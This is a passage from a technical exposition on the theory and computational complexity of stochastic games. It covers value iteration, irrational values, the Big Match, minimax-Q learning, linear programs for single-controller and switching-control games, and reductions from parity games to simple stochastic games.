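| 0.9 | 66 |
| 0.99 | 917 |
| 0.999 | about 11,500 |
| 0.999999 | about 18.4 million |

For a fixed γ, the number of rounds grows only with the number of digits of precision. Each round solves one small linear program per state, so the computation takes polynomial time, provided one rounds the guesses along the way to limit their length. But if γ is part of the input, adding a 9 to a value such as 0.99 makes the input one digit longer and the computation more than ten times as long, so the running time is exponential in the length of the input. The method actually takes this long on some games. In a game with one state where the row player always receives 1, the guess after k rounds is too low by exactly $\gamma^k/(1-\gamma)$.

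A small error in the values can also lead to a larger error in the strategy. If the guesses are within ε of the true values and the row player plays optimally in the tables built from them, the strategy's exploitability can be as high as 2γε/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.01, that is 1.98. To guarantee exploitability of at most 0.01, the row player would need guesses accurate to about 0.00005.

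### An irrational value and what it rules out

The smuggler's game has rational data, but its value, 2 − √2, is irrational. A matrix game with rational payoffs always has a rational value, because it can be solved as a linear program. If a linear program with rational data has an optimum, one can find the optimal value by solving a system of linear equations with rational coefficients, so the value is rational and cannot be 2 − √2. Value iteration solves a new linear program in every round and approaches the game's value without reaching it. Some restricted classes of stochastic games have rational values whenever their data are rational, and a single linear program solves them.

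*Values of Absorbing Recursive Games Express All Real Algebraic Numbers* (2026) proves that every real root of a polynomial with integer coefficients, including irrational roots, is the value of some game with rational data and undiscounted payoffs. This holds even among games with only one state that play can leave.

A computer can still handle such a number exactly, by storing a polynomial and an interval that contains just one of its roots. For the smuggler this would be z² − 4z + 2 and the interval from 0 to 1. But the polynomials can get very large, and comparing the value with a given number can be hard. Suppose a chance move picks one of many small games with equal probability, and each has a value involving a different square root. Deciding whether the whole game is worth at least 1/2 then means deciding whether a sum of square roots exceeds some whole number. One can compute the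 sum to many digits, but nobody has proved that polynomially many are always enough to tell. Yannakakis (2008), in *Equilibria, Fixed Points, and Complexity Classes*, reports a result he obtained with Kousha Etessami, that this square-root-sum problem reduces to deciding whether the value of a Shapley game is at least a given number. A polynomial-time algorithm for that decision would therefore settle a problem that has been open since the 1970s, though the reduction doesn't prove the decision intractable.

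### Exact solutions when there are few states

In 2011 Kristoffer Hansen, Michal Koucký, Niels Lauritzen, Peter Bro Miltersen and Elias Tsigaridas gave an exact algorithm that runs in time polynomial in the number of actions when the number of states is fixed. However, the exponent grows roughly like $n^{n^2}$ for $n$ states, so the algorithm is hard to use with even a handful of states.

Attia and Oliu-Barton found a formula that leads to a better algorithm. When each player fixes a pure stationary strategy, the states follow a Markov chain, and the row player's expected total is a fraction N/D of two determinants. For every pair of such strategies, they replace this fraction with N − zD, using the same unknown number z throughout, and collect the results in one large matrix. The value of this matrix game is 0 exactly when z is the value of the stochastic game.

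In the smuggler's game, the strategy pair "always wait" and "always rest" gives N = 0 and D = 1 − γ = 1/2. The other three pairs end the game on the first night, so D = 1 and N is the payoff.

| | Always rest | Always patrol |
|---|---|---|
| Always wait | −z/2 | 1 − z |
| Always cross | 1 − z | −z |

For z between 0 and 1 this table has no saddle point, and its value is 0 when z²/2 = (1 − z)², which gives z = 2 − √2 again. Because the value of the table falls as z rises, bisection can approximate this solution without solving the quadratic, using one linear program for each guess. The value is positive at z = 0.5 and negative at z = 0.6, so the solution lies between them.

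The matrix has a row for every pure stationary strategy. With ten states and three actions in each, it has 3¹⁰ = 59,049 rows and as many columns. *New algorithms for solving stochastic games* (Oliu-Barton, 2018) turns the formula into algorithms that compute the exact value in time polynomial in the number of rows. Their running time is exponential in the number of states, while that of the 2011 algorithm was doubly exponential.

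### Approximation in polynomial time

For games with many states and γ close to 1, the realistic goal is to approximate the values. In 2008, Yannakakis could report only that this problem, like finding a two-player Nash equilibrium, belongs to PPAD. In April 2026, *Faster Approximate Fixed Points of ℓ∞-Contractions* brought the running time below exponential. That October, *A Quasipolynomial Algorithm for ℓ∞ Contractions* (Soleymani and Farina, 2026) reduced it to quasipolynomial, which is more than polynomial but far less than exponential.

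Value iteration is slow because each application of Φ may move the guesses only a tiny distance, even when the true values are far away. The newer methods use only the direction of the move. Since Φ shrinks the largest error, it must move the guess towards the true value in the state where the guess is furthest off. In other states it may move the guess the wrong way, and we don't know which state has the largest error.

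Soleymani and Farina keep a cube that contains the list of true values. In each round, and for each state, their algorithm pushes one of the two opposite faces inwards by an eighth of the cube's width. About 104 rounds shrink the cube to a millionth of its original width, whatever γ is. The difficulty lies in knowing which face is safe to move. The algorithm gets weak evidence by solving smaller problems with half of the states and then combines many such answers by majority vote. With d states, the total work is at most

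$$\left(\log\frac{1}{(1-\gamma)\,\varepsilon}\right)^{C\log^2 d}$$

for some constant C.

In November, Lu and colleagues proved a lemma that removes the log² d from the exponent. It adapts a construction from OpenAI's linear programming paper, which reweights a huge pool of guesses about the fixed point much as multiplicative weights reweights actions. The lemma covers every map that never increases the largest difference between two lists. Lu and colleagues apply it to turn-based games without chance moves, but the Shapley operator also qualifies once the payoffs are multiplied by 1 − γ to keep the values between 0 and 1. Linear programming evaluates this operator in polynomial time, so the lemma gives a polynomial-time approximation for simultaneous-move games even when γ is part of the input. Soleymani and Farina had said that any such algorithm would have this consequence.

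I don't expect anyone to run it, because the number of evaluations in the proof grows like d⁶⁰. Value iteration remains the sensible choice unless γ is extremely close to 1.

The contraction property is essential here. The Shapley operator is also monotone, since raising the guesses never lowers the resulting values, and *Tarski's Theorem, Supermodular Games, and the Complexity of Equilibria* (2019) reduced approximating Shapley's values to finding a fixed point of a general monotone map. *No Polynomial-Time Algorithm For Tarski Fixed Points Unless Cryptographic Assumptions Fail* (2026) gives strong evidence that monotonicity alone is not enough to find such a point in polynomial time, so this reduction no longer looks like a way to approximate the values efficiently.

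### The Big Match and games without discounting

Very patient players, for whom γ = 1, care about the long-run average payoff per round. The Shapley operator is then no longer a contraction, and optimal strategies may not exist. If the smuggler's cargo never loses worth, crossing each night with a small probability p gets it through with probability at least 1 − p, so the value of the game is 1. But a smuggler who sets p = 0 never crosses if the guard never patrols, so no strategy guarantees that value.

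In Dean Gillette's Big Match of 1957, the column player picks Left or Right each day, and the row player picks Stop or Continue.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | 1 on this and every later day | 0 on this and every later day |
| Continue | 0 today | 1 today |

A column player who tosses a fair coin every day holds the average to 1/2. Securing 1/2 is much harder for the row player. If they stop with the same positive probability every day, they will eventually stop against a column player who always picks Right, and the average is 0. If they never stop, a column player who always picks Left also holds the average to 0. So no stationary strategy guarantees the row player more than 0.

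This difficulty does not arise with discounting. When the total is multiplied by 1 − γ to make it a weighted average, the value is 1/2 for every γ. The row player secures it by stopping each day with probability (1 − γ)/(2 − γ), which is about 1 per cent at γ = 0.99. This probability falls to 0 as γ approaches 1, so the limiting strategy is never to stop, which is useless.

David Blackwell and Thomas Ferguson solved the game in 1968 with a strategy that keeps count. Let R and L be the numbers of times the column player has picked Right and Left so far. The row player chooses a whole number N in advance and stops with probability

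$$\frac{1}{(N+1+R-L)^2}.$$

The row player becomes more likely to stop after many Lefts, when they have earned little and stopping pays off if Left comes up again, and less likely to stop after many Rights. Under the formula, the chance of stopping on Right exceeds the chance of stopping on Left by at most 1/(N + 1). While play continues, Left can be ahead by at most N, so the long-run average without stopping is at least about 1/2. These two bounds guarantee a long-run average of at least N/(2(N + 1)), which is 0.49 for N = 49. The row player can get as close to 1/2 as they like, but only with unbounded memory.

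Truman Bewley and Elon Kohlberg proved in 1976 that the discounted values of every finite stochastic game, written as weighted averages, converge as γ approaches 1. In the early 1980s Jean-François Mertens and Abraham Neyman showed that the limit is the value of the undiscounted game. For any small ε, each player has a single strategy that guarantees a result within ε of this value in all sufficiently long games, without knowing how long the game will last. The strategy generalises the one for the Big Match. In each round the player acts optimally for some discount factor, which moves closer to 1 after good results and away from it after bad ones. Attia and Oliu-Barton note that the player must see the payoffs during play, which optimal play in a discounted game doesn't require.

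Computing the undiscounted value is harder because approximating it with a discounted game may require a discount factor as close to 1 as $1-2^{-2^b}$, where b grows polynomially with the input. Writing this number in binary takes $2^b$ digits, so the polynomial-time approximation for discounted games does not carry over. Asadi and Chatterjee (2026) show in *The Computational Complexity of Concurrent Stochastic Games* that an approximate value still has a short proof. They write each number as a sum of a few signed powers of two, with the exponents in binary. The proof consists of a strategy for each player and, for each strategy, upper and lower bounds on the value of every state against the opponent's best reply. A checker applies the corresponding one-player operator to the bounds once. If this lowers none of the lower bounds, they are valid, because repeating it could only raise them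 towards the true values.

Checking a proof takes polynomial time, but nobody knows how to find one that fast. There is also little evidence that finding one is hard. The only lower bound Asadi and Chatterjee list for approximation is the difficulty of simple stochastic games, a turn-based class for which a polynomial-time algorithm now exists. But they prove that deciding whether the exact value reaches a threshold is at least as hard as determining whether a given sequence of additions, subtractions and multiplications, starting from 0 and 1, ends in a positive number. Repeated squaring can make that number too long to write out. This hardness result holds even if there are no chance moves, each player has two actions and the threshold is 1/2.

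### Learning a game from play

All these algorithms start from known payoffs and transition probabilities. Reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error, has to do without them. Michael Littman's minimax-Q of 1994 applies Shapley's idea in this setting. The learner keeps an estimate Q(s, i, j) of what it is worth to choose action i against action j in state s. After seeing a payoff r and a next state s′, it updates that one entry:

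$$Q(s,i,j)\;\leftarrow\;(1-\alpha)\,Q(s,i,j)+\alpha\,\big(r+\gamma\operatorname{val}Q(s')\big),$$

where α is a step size between 0 and 1 and val Q(s′) is the value of the table of estimates for s′, which a linear program computes. Each update is a noisy piece of value iteration. The estimates converge to the true values if the players keep trying every pair of actions in every state and the step sizes shrink at a suitable rate.

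Ordinary Q-learning, the one-player method, uses the value of the learner's best action where minimax-Q uses the value of a table, and it treats the opponent as part of the environment. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) lists this among the correspondences between games and decision processes that fail, because the environment changes when the opponent is also learning. Littman compared the two methods on a simple soccer game played on a grid. He froze each trained player and then trained a challenger to beat it, the same kind of test that later revealed weaknesses in the Go programs. The Q-learners' deterministic strategies lost every game to their challengers, while the minimax-Q players won more than a third of theirs, less than the half that an optimal strategy would have secured.

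Convergence in the limit doesn't tell a learner how much experience it needs. In 2020 Kaiqing Zhang, Sham Kakade, Tamer Başar and Lin Yang studied learners who can sample any state and pair of actions from a simulator. With S states, A actions for the row player and B for the column player, they showed that on the order of

$$\frac{S\,A\,B}{(1-\gamma)^3\,\varepsilon^2}$$

samples are enough to find the values to within ε, ignoring logarithms. Their lower bound has A + B in place of AB. For games with a fixed number of rounds H, Gen Li, Yuejie Chi, Yuting Wei and Yuxin Chen closed this gap in 2022 with an algorithm that needs about H⁴S(A + B)/ε² samples, which is optimal up to logarithms. With ten actions each, replacing the product by the sum means 20 instead of 100.

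The lower bound also contains the factor (1 − γ)³, so raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 multiplies the experience a learner needs by about a thousand. When the rules are known, a computer can now solve the game in polynomial time even if γ is very close to 1, but a learner that has to discover the rules cannot.

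## Stochastic games that a single linear program solves

Value iteration solves a new batch of small linear programs in every round, and it can need millions of rounds when γ is close to 1. Some stochastic games, the simplest of which have no opponent, can instead be solved with a single linear program whose size does not depend on γ.

### One player

In a Markov decision process, the value v(s) of a state is the most the player can expect to earn from there. No action can yield more than that, so the values satisfy one inequality for each state and action. The linear program looks for the smallest numbers that satisfy them all:

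$$\text{minimise } \sum_s v(s)\quad\text{subject to}\quad v(s)\;\ge\; r(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,v(s')\ \text{ for all } s,a .$$

To see why this works, let T be the one-player version of the Shapley operator, which replaces each v(s) with the largest right-hand side for that state. An admissible list satisfies v ≥ Tv. Applying T to both sides of an inequality preserves it, so v ≥ Tv ≥ T²v and so on, and these lists converge to the true values. So every admissible list is at least as large as the true values in every state, and the true values are themselves admissible.

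The machine in the earlier example earns 6 a day when run gently and 10 when run hard, and it has an even chance of breaking after each hard day. A broken machine is worth 0, so the only unknown is v, the value of a working machine. With γ = 0.9, the constraints are v ≥ 6 + 0.9v and v ≥ 10 + 0.45v, which simplify to v ≥ 60 and v ≥ 18.2. The smallest v that satisfies both is 60.

The dual counts visits. Imagine starting the process once in every state, and let x(s, a) be the expected number of times the player takes action a in state s, where a visit in round t counts as γᵗ. The dual program is

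$$\text{maximise } \sum_{s,a} r(s,a)\,x(s,a)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_a x(s',a)=1+\gamma\sum_{s,a}P(s'\mid s,a)\,x(s,a)\ \text{ for all } s',$$

with x ≥ 0. The equation for s′ says that every visit to s′ is either the start there or an arrival from the round before. For the machine, let g and h be the discounted numbers of days of gentle and hard use. The equation is g + h = 1 + 0.9g + 0.45h, and the best solution is g = 10 and h = 0, which earns 60.

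The n states give n equations, so a corner of this region has at most n positive variables. Each state is visited at least once, so each has exactly one positive variable. A corner is therefore a strategy that picks one action per state, and a step of the simplex method changes the action in a single state.

### Ye's theorem

Yinyu Ye proved in *The Simplex and Policy-Iteration Methods Are Strongly Polynomial* that for a fixed discount factor, Dantzig's original simplex rule solves these programs in strongly polynomial time. The proof depends on the visit counts. In any strategy, an action in use has a count of at least 1, and all the counts add up to n/(1 − γ). In outline:

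1. Dantzig's rule picks the action with the largest advantage Δ, meaning the gain from using it once and then returning to the current strategy. The optimal strategy makes n/(1 − γ) discounted visits and gains at most Δ on each, so the current strategy is at most Δn/(1 − γ) below the optimum.
2. The new strategy uses the chosen action at least once, so the step gains at least Δ. It therefore closes at least a fraction (1 − γ)/n of the gap.
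3. Some action in the starting strategy accounts for at least a fraction (1 − γ)/n of the initial gap each time the player uses it. Once the gap has shrunk below that amount, no later strategy can include this action. That takes about (n/(1 − γ)) ln(n/(1 − γ)) steps.
4. The argument then starts again from the current strategy and rules out another action. With m actions in all, this can happen at most m times.

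The total is of order

$$\frac{mn}{1-\gamma}\,\log\frac{n}{1-\gamma},$$

however many digits the rewards have. Ye proved the same bound for policy iteration, Ronald Howard's 1960 method, which changes the action in every state where a change would help. Hansen, Miltersen and Zwick (2010), in *Strategy iteration is strongly polynomial for 2-player turn-based stochastic games*, removed the factor n from the bound for policy iteration.

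The discount factor has to stay fixed because this bound, like that of value iteration, is exponential in the number of digits in γ. Hansen and colleagues report that policy iteration can in fact take exponentially many steps when γ is part of the input. When no action involves chance, the simplex method takes at most order n³m² log² n steps whatever γ is, as Post and Ye (2012) prove in *The simplex method is strongly polynomial for deterministic Markov decision processes*. Without chance, every strategy ends up going round a cycle of states. The proof measures progress separately for states off the cycle, whose visit counts are at most n, and states on it, whose counts are at least 1/(n(1 − γ)).

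OpenAI's strongly polynomial algorithm for linear programs covers Markov decision processes with any γ, with or without chance.

### Where the second player breaks the program

With an opponent, the row player needs a mixture p(s) in each state. Its guarantee must hold against every column, so the natural program is to maximise the sum of the v(s) subject to

$$v(s)\;\le\;\sum_i p_i(s)\Big[r(s,i,j)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,i,j)\,v(s')\Big]\ \text{ for all } s,j .$$

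This program is correct but not linear, because it multiplies the unknown probabilities $p_i(s)$ by the unknown values v(s′). In the smuggler's game, where p is the probability of waiting, the constraints are v ≤ p against a patrol and v ≤ pv/2 + (1 − p) against a resting guard. Both hold with equality at the optimum. Substituting p = v into the second gives v² − 4v + 2 = 0, where the product pv has produced the quadratic term that makes the value irrational.

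Vrieze, in *Stochastic Games, Practical Motivation and the Orderfield Property for Special Classes*, points out that researchers looking for games with rational solutions have mostly sought conditions that remove this product. A class of games has the orderfield property if one can compute a solution from the data using only addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. Rational data then give a rational value and rational optimal strategies.

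### When only one player moves the state

Suppose the column player alone determines the transition probabilities, while both players still affect the payoff. Then P(s′ | s, i, j) becomes P(s′ | s, j), and the future is worth the same whichever row the row player chooses. Averaging it over the rows multiplies it by $\sum_i p_i(s)=1$, so the product disappears:

$$v(s)\;\le\;\sum_i r(s,i,j)\,p_i(s)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,j)\,v(s')\ \text{ for all } s,j .$$

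Maximising the sum of the v(s) under these constraints, with each p(s) a probability distribution, is a linear program. Parthasarathy and Raghavan (1981) showed in *An orderfield property for stochastic games when one player controls transition probabilities* that these single-controller games have rational solutions when their data are rational.

The program finds the true values for much the same reason as before, with the inequalities reversed. If v and p are admissible, p(s) guarantees at least v(s) in the table built from v, so v ≤ Φv, where Φ is the Shapley operator. Applying Φ repeatedly gives an increasing sequence v ≤ Φv ≤ Φ²v ≤ … that converges to the true values, so no admissible v exceeds them in any state. The true values are themselves admissible when paired with an optimal p, so the program reaches its maximum there. At the maximum, the constraints ensure that p secures the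 true value in every table, so p is an optimal stationary strategy.

A game with ten states and three actions per player in each state needs 40 variables and 40 constraints, not counting the sign conditions. That is a tiny fraction of the number of rows in Attia and Oliu-Barton's matrix for a general game of that size. If the row player controls the transitions instead, the column player's program becomes linear by the same reasoning.

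### A worked example

Take the payoff matrix with rows (3, −1) and (−2, 1), and let γ = 1/2. If the column player chooses Left, they pay and play the same game again. If they choose Right, they pay and the game ends. With x as the probability of Top, the program is to maximise v subject to

- v ≤ 5x − 2 + v/2 (against Left),
- v ≤ 1 − 2x (against Right).

The Left constraint simplifies to v ≤ 10x − 4. The two limits meet at x = 5/12, where v = 1/6.

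To check this with the Shapley operator, add γv = 1/12 to the payoffs in the Left column.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 37/12 | −1 |
| Bottom | −23/12 | 1 |

If the row player chooses Top with probability 5/12, their expected payoff is (185 − 161)/144 = 1/6 against Left and −5/12 + 7/12 = 1/6 against Right. If the column player chooses Left with probability 2/7, the row player's expected payoff is 37/42 − 30/42 = 1/6 from Top and −23/42 + 30/42 = 1/6 from Bottom. The value of the table is therefore 1/6, the number we started from, so 1/6 is the operator's fixed point.

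The dual program gives the column player's strategy. Raghavan's *Finite-Step Algorithms for Single-Controller and Perfect Information Stochastic Games* computes each action's probability by dividing its dual variable by the total for its state. As in the one-player case, these variables are discounted visit counts. Here they are 1/3 for Left and 5/6 for Right, so the column player chooses Left with probability (1/3)/(1/3 + 5/6) = 2/7.

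The column player chooses Left with probability 2/7, as in the one-round game. This mixture has to make Top and Bottom equally good, and adding the same amount to both entries of a column doesn't change the difference between the rows. The row player's mixture does change. For a general γ, the row player chooses Top with probability (3 − γ)/(7 − 2γ), and the value is 1/(7 − 2γ). Both are rational whenever γ is, and solving the program takes no more work at γ = 0.999999 than at γ = 1/2, apart from handling longer numbers.

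### Inspectors, risk and long-run averages

In Vrieze's example of a single-controller game, an inspector visits one site a day while a violator picks a site where they hope to go unobserved. The state is the inspector's current location, which determines travel costs. The violator's choice affects the inspector's loss that day but not where the inspector is the next day.

An engineering problem without a real opponent can have the same form. Risk-sensitive control penalises large swings in cost as well as high average cost. *Risk-sensitive control, single controller games and linear programming* (2023) treats it as a game against a fictitious player who picks the probabilities of the next state and is penalised for departing from the real ones. The actual controller influences only the payoff, so a linear program solves the game.

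That game concerns long-run average cost, with no discounting. For such games, the Big Match showed that a player may need unbounded memory to get near the value. There the row player alone decides when to stop, but the column player's choice on that day decides which payoff follows forever, so both influence the transition. In single-controller games, stationary strategies are enough. Raghavan credits Hordijk and Kallenberg, and Vrieze, with the linear program, which uses two numbers per state. It maximises the sum of the g(s) subject to

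$$g(s)\le\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,j)\,g(s'),\qquad g(s)+u(s)\le\sum_i r(s,i,j)\,p_i(s)+\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,j)\,u(s')$$

for all s and j. At the optimum, g(s) is the long-run average from s, while u(s) accounts for the temporary advantage of starting there.

Raghavan gives an example with two states. The payoff matrix has rows (3, 4) and (7, 0) in state 1, and rows (4, 1) and (0, 5) in state 2. From either state, Left leads to state 1 and Right to state 2. Choosing each column with probability 1/2 is optimal for the column player at every γ. The row player chooses Top with probability (7 + γ)/8 in state 1 and (5 − γ)/8 in state 2. As γ approaches 1, these probabilities approach 1 and 1/2, and playing Top with those limiting probabilities guarantees the row player an average payoff of 3. In the linear program, g is 3 in both states and u is 1 higher in state 1 than in state 2.

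### Separable rewards and state-independent transitions

A single linear program can solve a game in which both players influence the transitions if the rewards are separable, so that r(s, i, j) = a(s) + b(i, j), the transition probabilities P(s′ | i, j) do not depend on the current state, and each player has the same actions in every state. Vrieze motivates this class with companies that pay a pollution tax. The tax level is the state, and next year's level depends only on this year's emissions.

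One matrix game then solves the whole stochastic game:

$$v(s)=a(s)+\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\operatorname{val}\Big[b(i,j)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid i,j)\,a(s')\Big].$$

The current choices affect the next state's bonus a(s′) but nothing after that, so the players can count this bonus as part of the current payoff. They then use the same mixture of actions in every state.

For example, let b be the matrix with rows (3, −1) and (−2, 1), and let γ = 1/2. State A has no bonus and state B has a bonus of 2. Top with Left and Bottom with Right lead to B, and the other pairs lead to A. Adding half the bonus to the entries that lead to B gives a matrix with rows (4, −1) and (−2, 2), whose value is 2/3. The game is therefore worth 4/3 from A and 10/3 from B, and the row player chooses Top with probability 4/9 in both states. According to Vrieze, neither condition is enough alone, since games that meet only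 one can have irrational solutions.

### Switching control

In a switching-control game, one player controls the transitions out of each state, and that player can differ from state to state. Vrieze gives the example of a country with two dominant parties, where the state is the sitting president's party and each party's chances at the next election depend on how that president performs. *Ordered field property for stochastic games* showed in 1981 that these games also have optimal stationary strategies with rational probabilities when the data are rational.

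No single program covers all the states, since the row player's probabilities still multiply the unknown values wherever the row player is in control. One can instead alternate:

1. Fix a mixture for the row player in every state they control.
2. Only the column player's choices can now change the transition probabilities, so a linear program solves the remaining game. Call its values v.
3. In each state the row player controls, build the table from v, find an optimal mixture and adopt it. Return to step 2, and stop when these tables are worth no more than v.

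The values never fall from one pass to the next. The procedure also ends after finitely many passes, because the feasible region of the linear program for step 3 never changes. In that program, the row player maximises $t+\sum_i c_i p_i$ subject to $t\le\sum_i r(s,i,j)\,p_i$ for every column j, where $c_i$ is the discounted worth of the future after row i. The values v enter only through the $c_i$, which appear only in the objective. The region therefore keeps the same corners, and the row player always chooses from the same finite list of mixtures. In the worked example, where the column player is the controller, the corresponding list has Left with probability 0, 2/7 or 1.

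The procedure is finite because it never repeats a combination of candidates, but that alone does not guarantee that it is fast. Three candidates in each of 20 states give about 3.5 billion combinations. Exact values can also be recovered from a sufficiently close approximation, because the values of a switching-control game are fractions of polynomial length. The polynomial-time approximation algorithm for simultaneous-move games can in principle compute such an approximation.

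Vrieze also considers games in which the rewards and the transition probabilities are each a sum of one term per player, as when two fishing fleets deplete the same stock. Each entry of a state's table is then a number that depends on the row plus one that depends on the column. Each player therefore has an action that is best whatever the other does, so neither needs to randomise. There is still no obvious linear program, because the value is a maximum over rows plus a minimum over columns. A linear program can lower v until it meets a maximum or raise it until it meets a minimum, but here it would have to do both at once. Games in which the players take turns are difficult for the same reason.

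### The general nonlinear program

For any other discounted game, one can keep the products and accept a harder problem. Filar, Schultz and colleagues (1991), in *Nonlinear programming and stationary equilibria in stochastic games*, extended Mangasarian and Stone's program for two-player games to stochastic games with any number of players. In the zero-sum case, the variables are stationary strategies p and q, a lower bound L(s) and an upper bound U(s), with

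$$\sum_i p_i(s)\Big[r(s,i,j)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,i,j)L(s')\Big]\ge L(s),\qquad \sum_j q_j(s)\Big[r(s,i,j)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,i,j)U(s')\Big]\le U(s)$$

for every column j on the left and every row i on the right. The strategy p then guarantees at least L(s) from state s, and q holds the row player to at most U(s). With D = U − L, the program minimises

$$\sum_s\Big[D(s)-\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,p,q)\,D(s')\Big].$$

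The minimum is always 0, and it occurs exactly when p and q are optimal and both bounds equal the value.

The products make the problem nonconvex, so a downhill search can get stuck at a positive value. This failure is easy to detect because the global minimum is known in advance to be zero. A small positive value is still useful, because Filar and colleagues prove that if the objective is δ, neither player can gain more than δ/(1 − γ) by changing strategy. With γ = 0.99, an objective of 0.0001 limits the gain to 0.01.

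For zero-sum games with long-run average payoffs, there is a program whose minimum is the smallest total gap, summed over starting states, between what the two players can guarantee with stationary strategies. The minimum is 1/2 in the Big Match, where stationary strategies guarantee the row player only 0.

| Class (discounted) | Method | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Markov decision process | One linear program | Exact; simplex is strongly polynomial for fixed γ |
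| Single controller | One linear program | Exact, in strongly polynomial time for any γ |
| Separable rewards, state-independent transitions | One matrix game | Exact, with the same mixture in every state |
| Switching control | A sequence of linear programs | Exact after finitely many, possibly very many |
| Turn-based | The 2026 algorithm that Kalai lists | Optimal strategies in polynomial time |
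| General | Nonlinear program | Gain from deviating at most δ/(1 − γ) if the search reaches δ |

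## Games in which the players take turns, and polynomial time

A stochastic game is turn-based if, in every state, either one player chooses or chance does. Backgammon is an example, because the players take turns and dice decide part of each move. In a state where a player chooses, the payoff table that Shapley's method builds has a single row or a single column. Its value is therefore its largest entry if the maximiser chooses and its smallest if the minimiser does.

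In 1992 Anne Condon studied a minimal version, the simple stochastic game. A token moves along the arrows of a finite graph. The maximiser picks the next arrow in some states, the minimiser picks it in others, and a fair coin toss decides it in the rest. The only payoffs come at two final states, a win and a loss for the maximiser. The value of a state is the probability that the maximiser wins from there when both sides play optimally.

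Here is a small example:

- At the start, the maximiser can take a gamble that wins with probability 0.4 or hand the move to the minimiser.
- The minimiser can choose a gamble that the maximiser wins with probability 0.6, or toss a fair coin. Heads is a win for the maximiser, and tails returns the token to the start.

### Pure strategies and rational values

Shapley's proof shows that a player in a discounted game can secure the value by playing optimally in each state's table. In a turn-based game, each table has only one row or column, so the player whose turn it is picks the best entry, and neither player needs to randomise or remember earlier moves.

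Simple stochastic games have no discounting, and their equations can have false solutions. Suppose the maximiser can take a gamble that wins with probability 0.4 or go to a state that leads straight back. The equation v = max(0.4, v) holds for every v from 0.4 to 1, but the true value is 0.4, because the maximiser doesn't win by cycling forever. Condon fixes this by letting every move end in a loss with some tiny probability, which makes the value operator a contraction with a single fixed point. If the probability is small enough, optimal pure strategies in the altered game are also optimal in the original, and such a probability can be written with a polynomial number of digits.

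Thomas Liggett and Steven Lippman proved in 1969 that pure stationary strategies also suffice for the long-run average payoff in turn-based games, so these games avoid the difficulty of the Big Match.

Once both players have fixed pure stationary strategies, the winning probabilities solve a system of linear equations with rational coefficients. The values are therefore rational, unlike the smuggler's 2 − √2. If a coin-toss state has value x and leads to states with values y and z, its equation is 2x − y − z = 0. The absolute values of the coefficients add up to 4, so with k coin-toss states the determinant of the system, and therefore the denominator of every value, is at most 4ᵏ. Two different fractions with such denominators are at least 1/16ᵏ apart, so an approximation with slightly more than 4k correct binary digits determines the exact value.

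### Short proofs for both answers

If the maximiser can win with probability at least 1/2, an optimal strategy for the maximiser proves it. This strategy is just a list with one arrow per state. Once it is fixed, the minimiser faces a Markov decision process, and linear programming finds their best reply in polynomial time. In the example, "hand over the move" is such a proof, since the maximiser still wins with probability 0.6 against the minimiser's best reply. If the maximiser can't win with probability at least 1/2, an optimal strategy for the minimiser proves that in the same way.

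A decision problem is in NP if every yes answer has a proof that a computer can check in polynomial time, and in coNP if every no answer has one. The decision problem for turn-based games is in both, so it can't be NP-complete unless the two classes are equal, which most complexity theorists doubt. For turn-based discounted games, the list of values serves as a proof, and this proof is unique because only one list satisfies the equations.

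Linear programming once had the same status. A plan and a set of dual weights together prove that the plan is optimal, but the first polynomial-time algorithm came only in 1979. Games took longer. In October 2026, *Strategy recovery for Mean-Payoff Games is as hard as solving them* (Dorfman and Zwick, 2026) still described a close relative of Condon's problem as one of the simplest combinatorial problems in both classes without a known polynomial-time algorithm, but this was out of date by the end of November.

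### From parity games to simple stochastic games

Much of the interest in these games comes from software verification. In a parity game, two players, Even and Odd, move a token forever around a finite graph. Each state has a whole number called its priority, and Even wins if the highest priority that occurs infinitely often is even. For example, if the states in which a lift has unanswered calls have priority 1, and those in which it has just answered them all have priority 2, Even wins exactly when the lift clears its calls infinitely often. Asadi and Chatterjee explain that one can translate requirements written in temporal logic, a standard language for such specifications, into automata that turn the system into a parity game.

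A chain of translations leads from parity games to Condon's games. Each takes polynomial time.

A parity game can be reduced to a mean-payoff game, which has no chance moves and in which the maximiser wants the highest long-run average payoff. Let the parity game have n states, and let each visit to a state of priority p give a payoff of (−n)ᵖ. When both players use pure stationary strategies, play ends up repeating a cycle that visits each of its states once. With ten states, for example, a visit to priority 1 gives −10 and a visit to priority 2 gives 100, so one state of priority 2 outweighs the other nine even if they are all on the cycle and have priority 1. In general, the highest priority on the cycle determines the sign of the average, so the average is positive exactly when Even wins.

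Mean-payoff games can be reduced to discounted games. Suppose the payoffs are whole numbers between −W and W. Under any pair of pure stationary strategies, play follows a path into a cycle, and the path and cycle together contain at most n states. Multiplying the discounted total by 1 − γ gives a weighted average that differs from the long-run average by at most 2nW(1 − γ), which equals 1/(2n²) when γ = 1 − 1/(4n³W). The long-run average is a fraction with a denominator of at most n, and two different fractions of this kind are more than 1/n² apart, so the discounted value determines the long-run average.

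To reduce a discounted game to a simple stochastic game, we first rescale the payoffs to lie between 0 and 1. After each move, play stops with probability 1 − γ, and the maximiser then wins with probability equal to that move's payoff r. The maximiser's chance of winning is (1 − γ)r plus γ times the value of the next state, which is the discounted equation with all payoffs scaled by 1 − γ. Fair coins can produce the necessary probabilities. For a chance of 0.4, we toss three coins to get a number from 0 to 7, count 0 and 1 as a win and 2, 3 and 4 as a loss, and toss all three again on anything higher.

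In *The Complexity of Mean Payoff Games*, Zwick and Paterson reduced mean-payoff games to simple stochastic games. They also solved mean-payoff games in pseudo-polynomial time, meaning polynomial in the magnitude of the payoffs rather than their number of digits. Their algorithm helps little with payoffs such as (−n)ᵖ, which are huge when there are many priorities.

Lu and colleagues point out that a simple stochastic game can also be turned into a mean-payoff game with chance moves by having the winning state pay 1 forever and everything else pay 0. Daniel Andersson and Peter Bro Miltersen showed in 2009 that simple stochastic games and the discounted and mean-payoff versions with chance moves are all equivalent, in the sense that a polynomial-time algorithm for any one of them gives a polynomial-time algorithm for the others.

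### Strategy iteration

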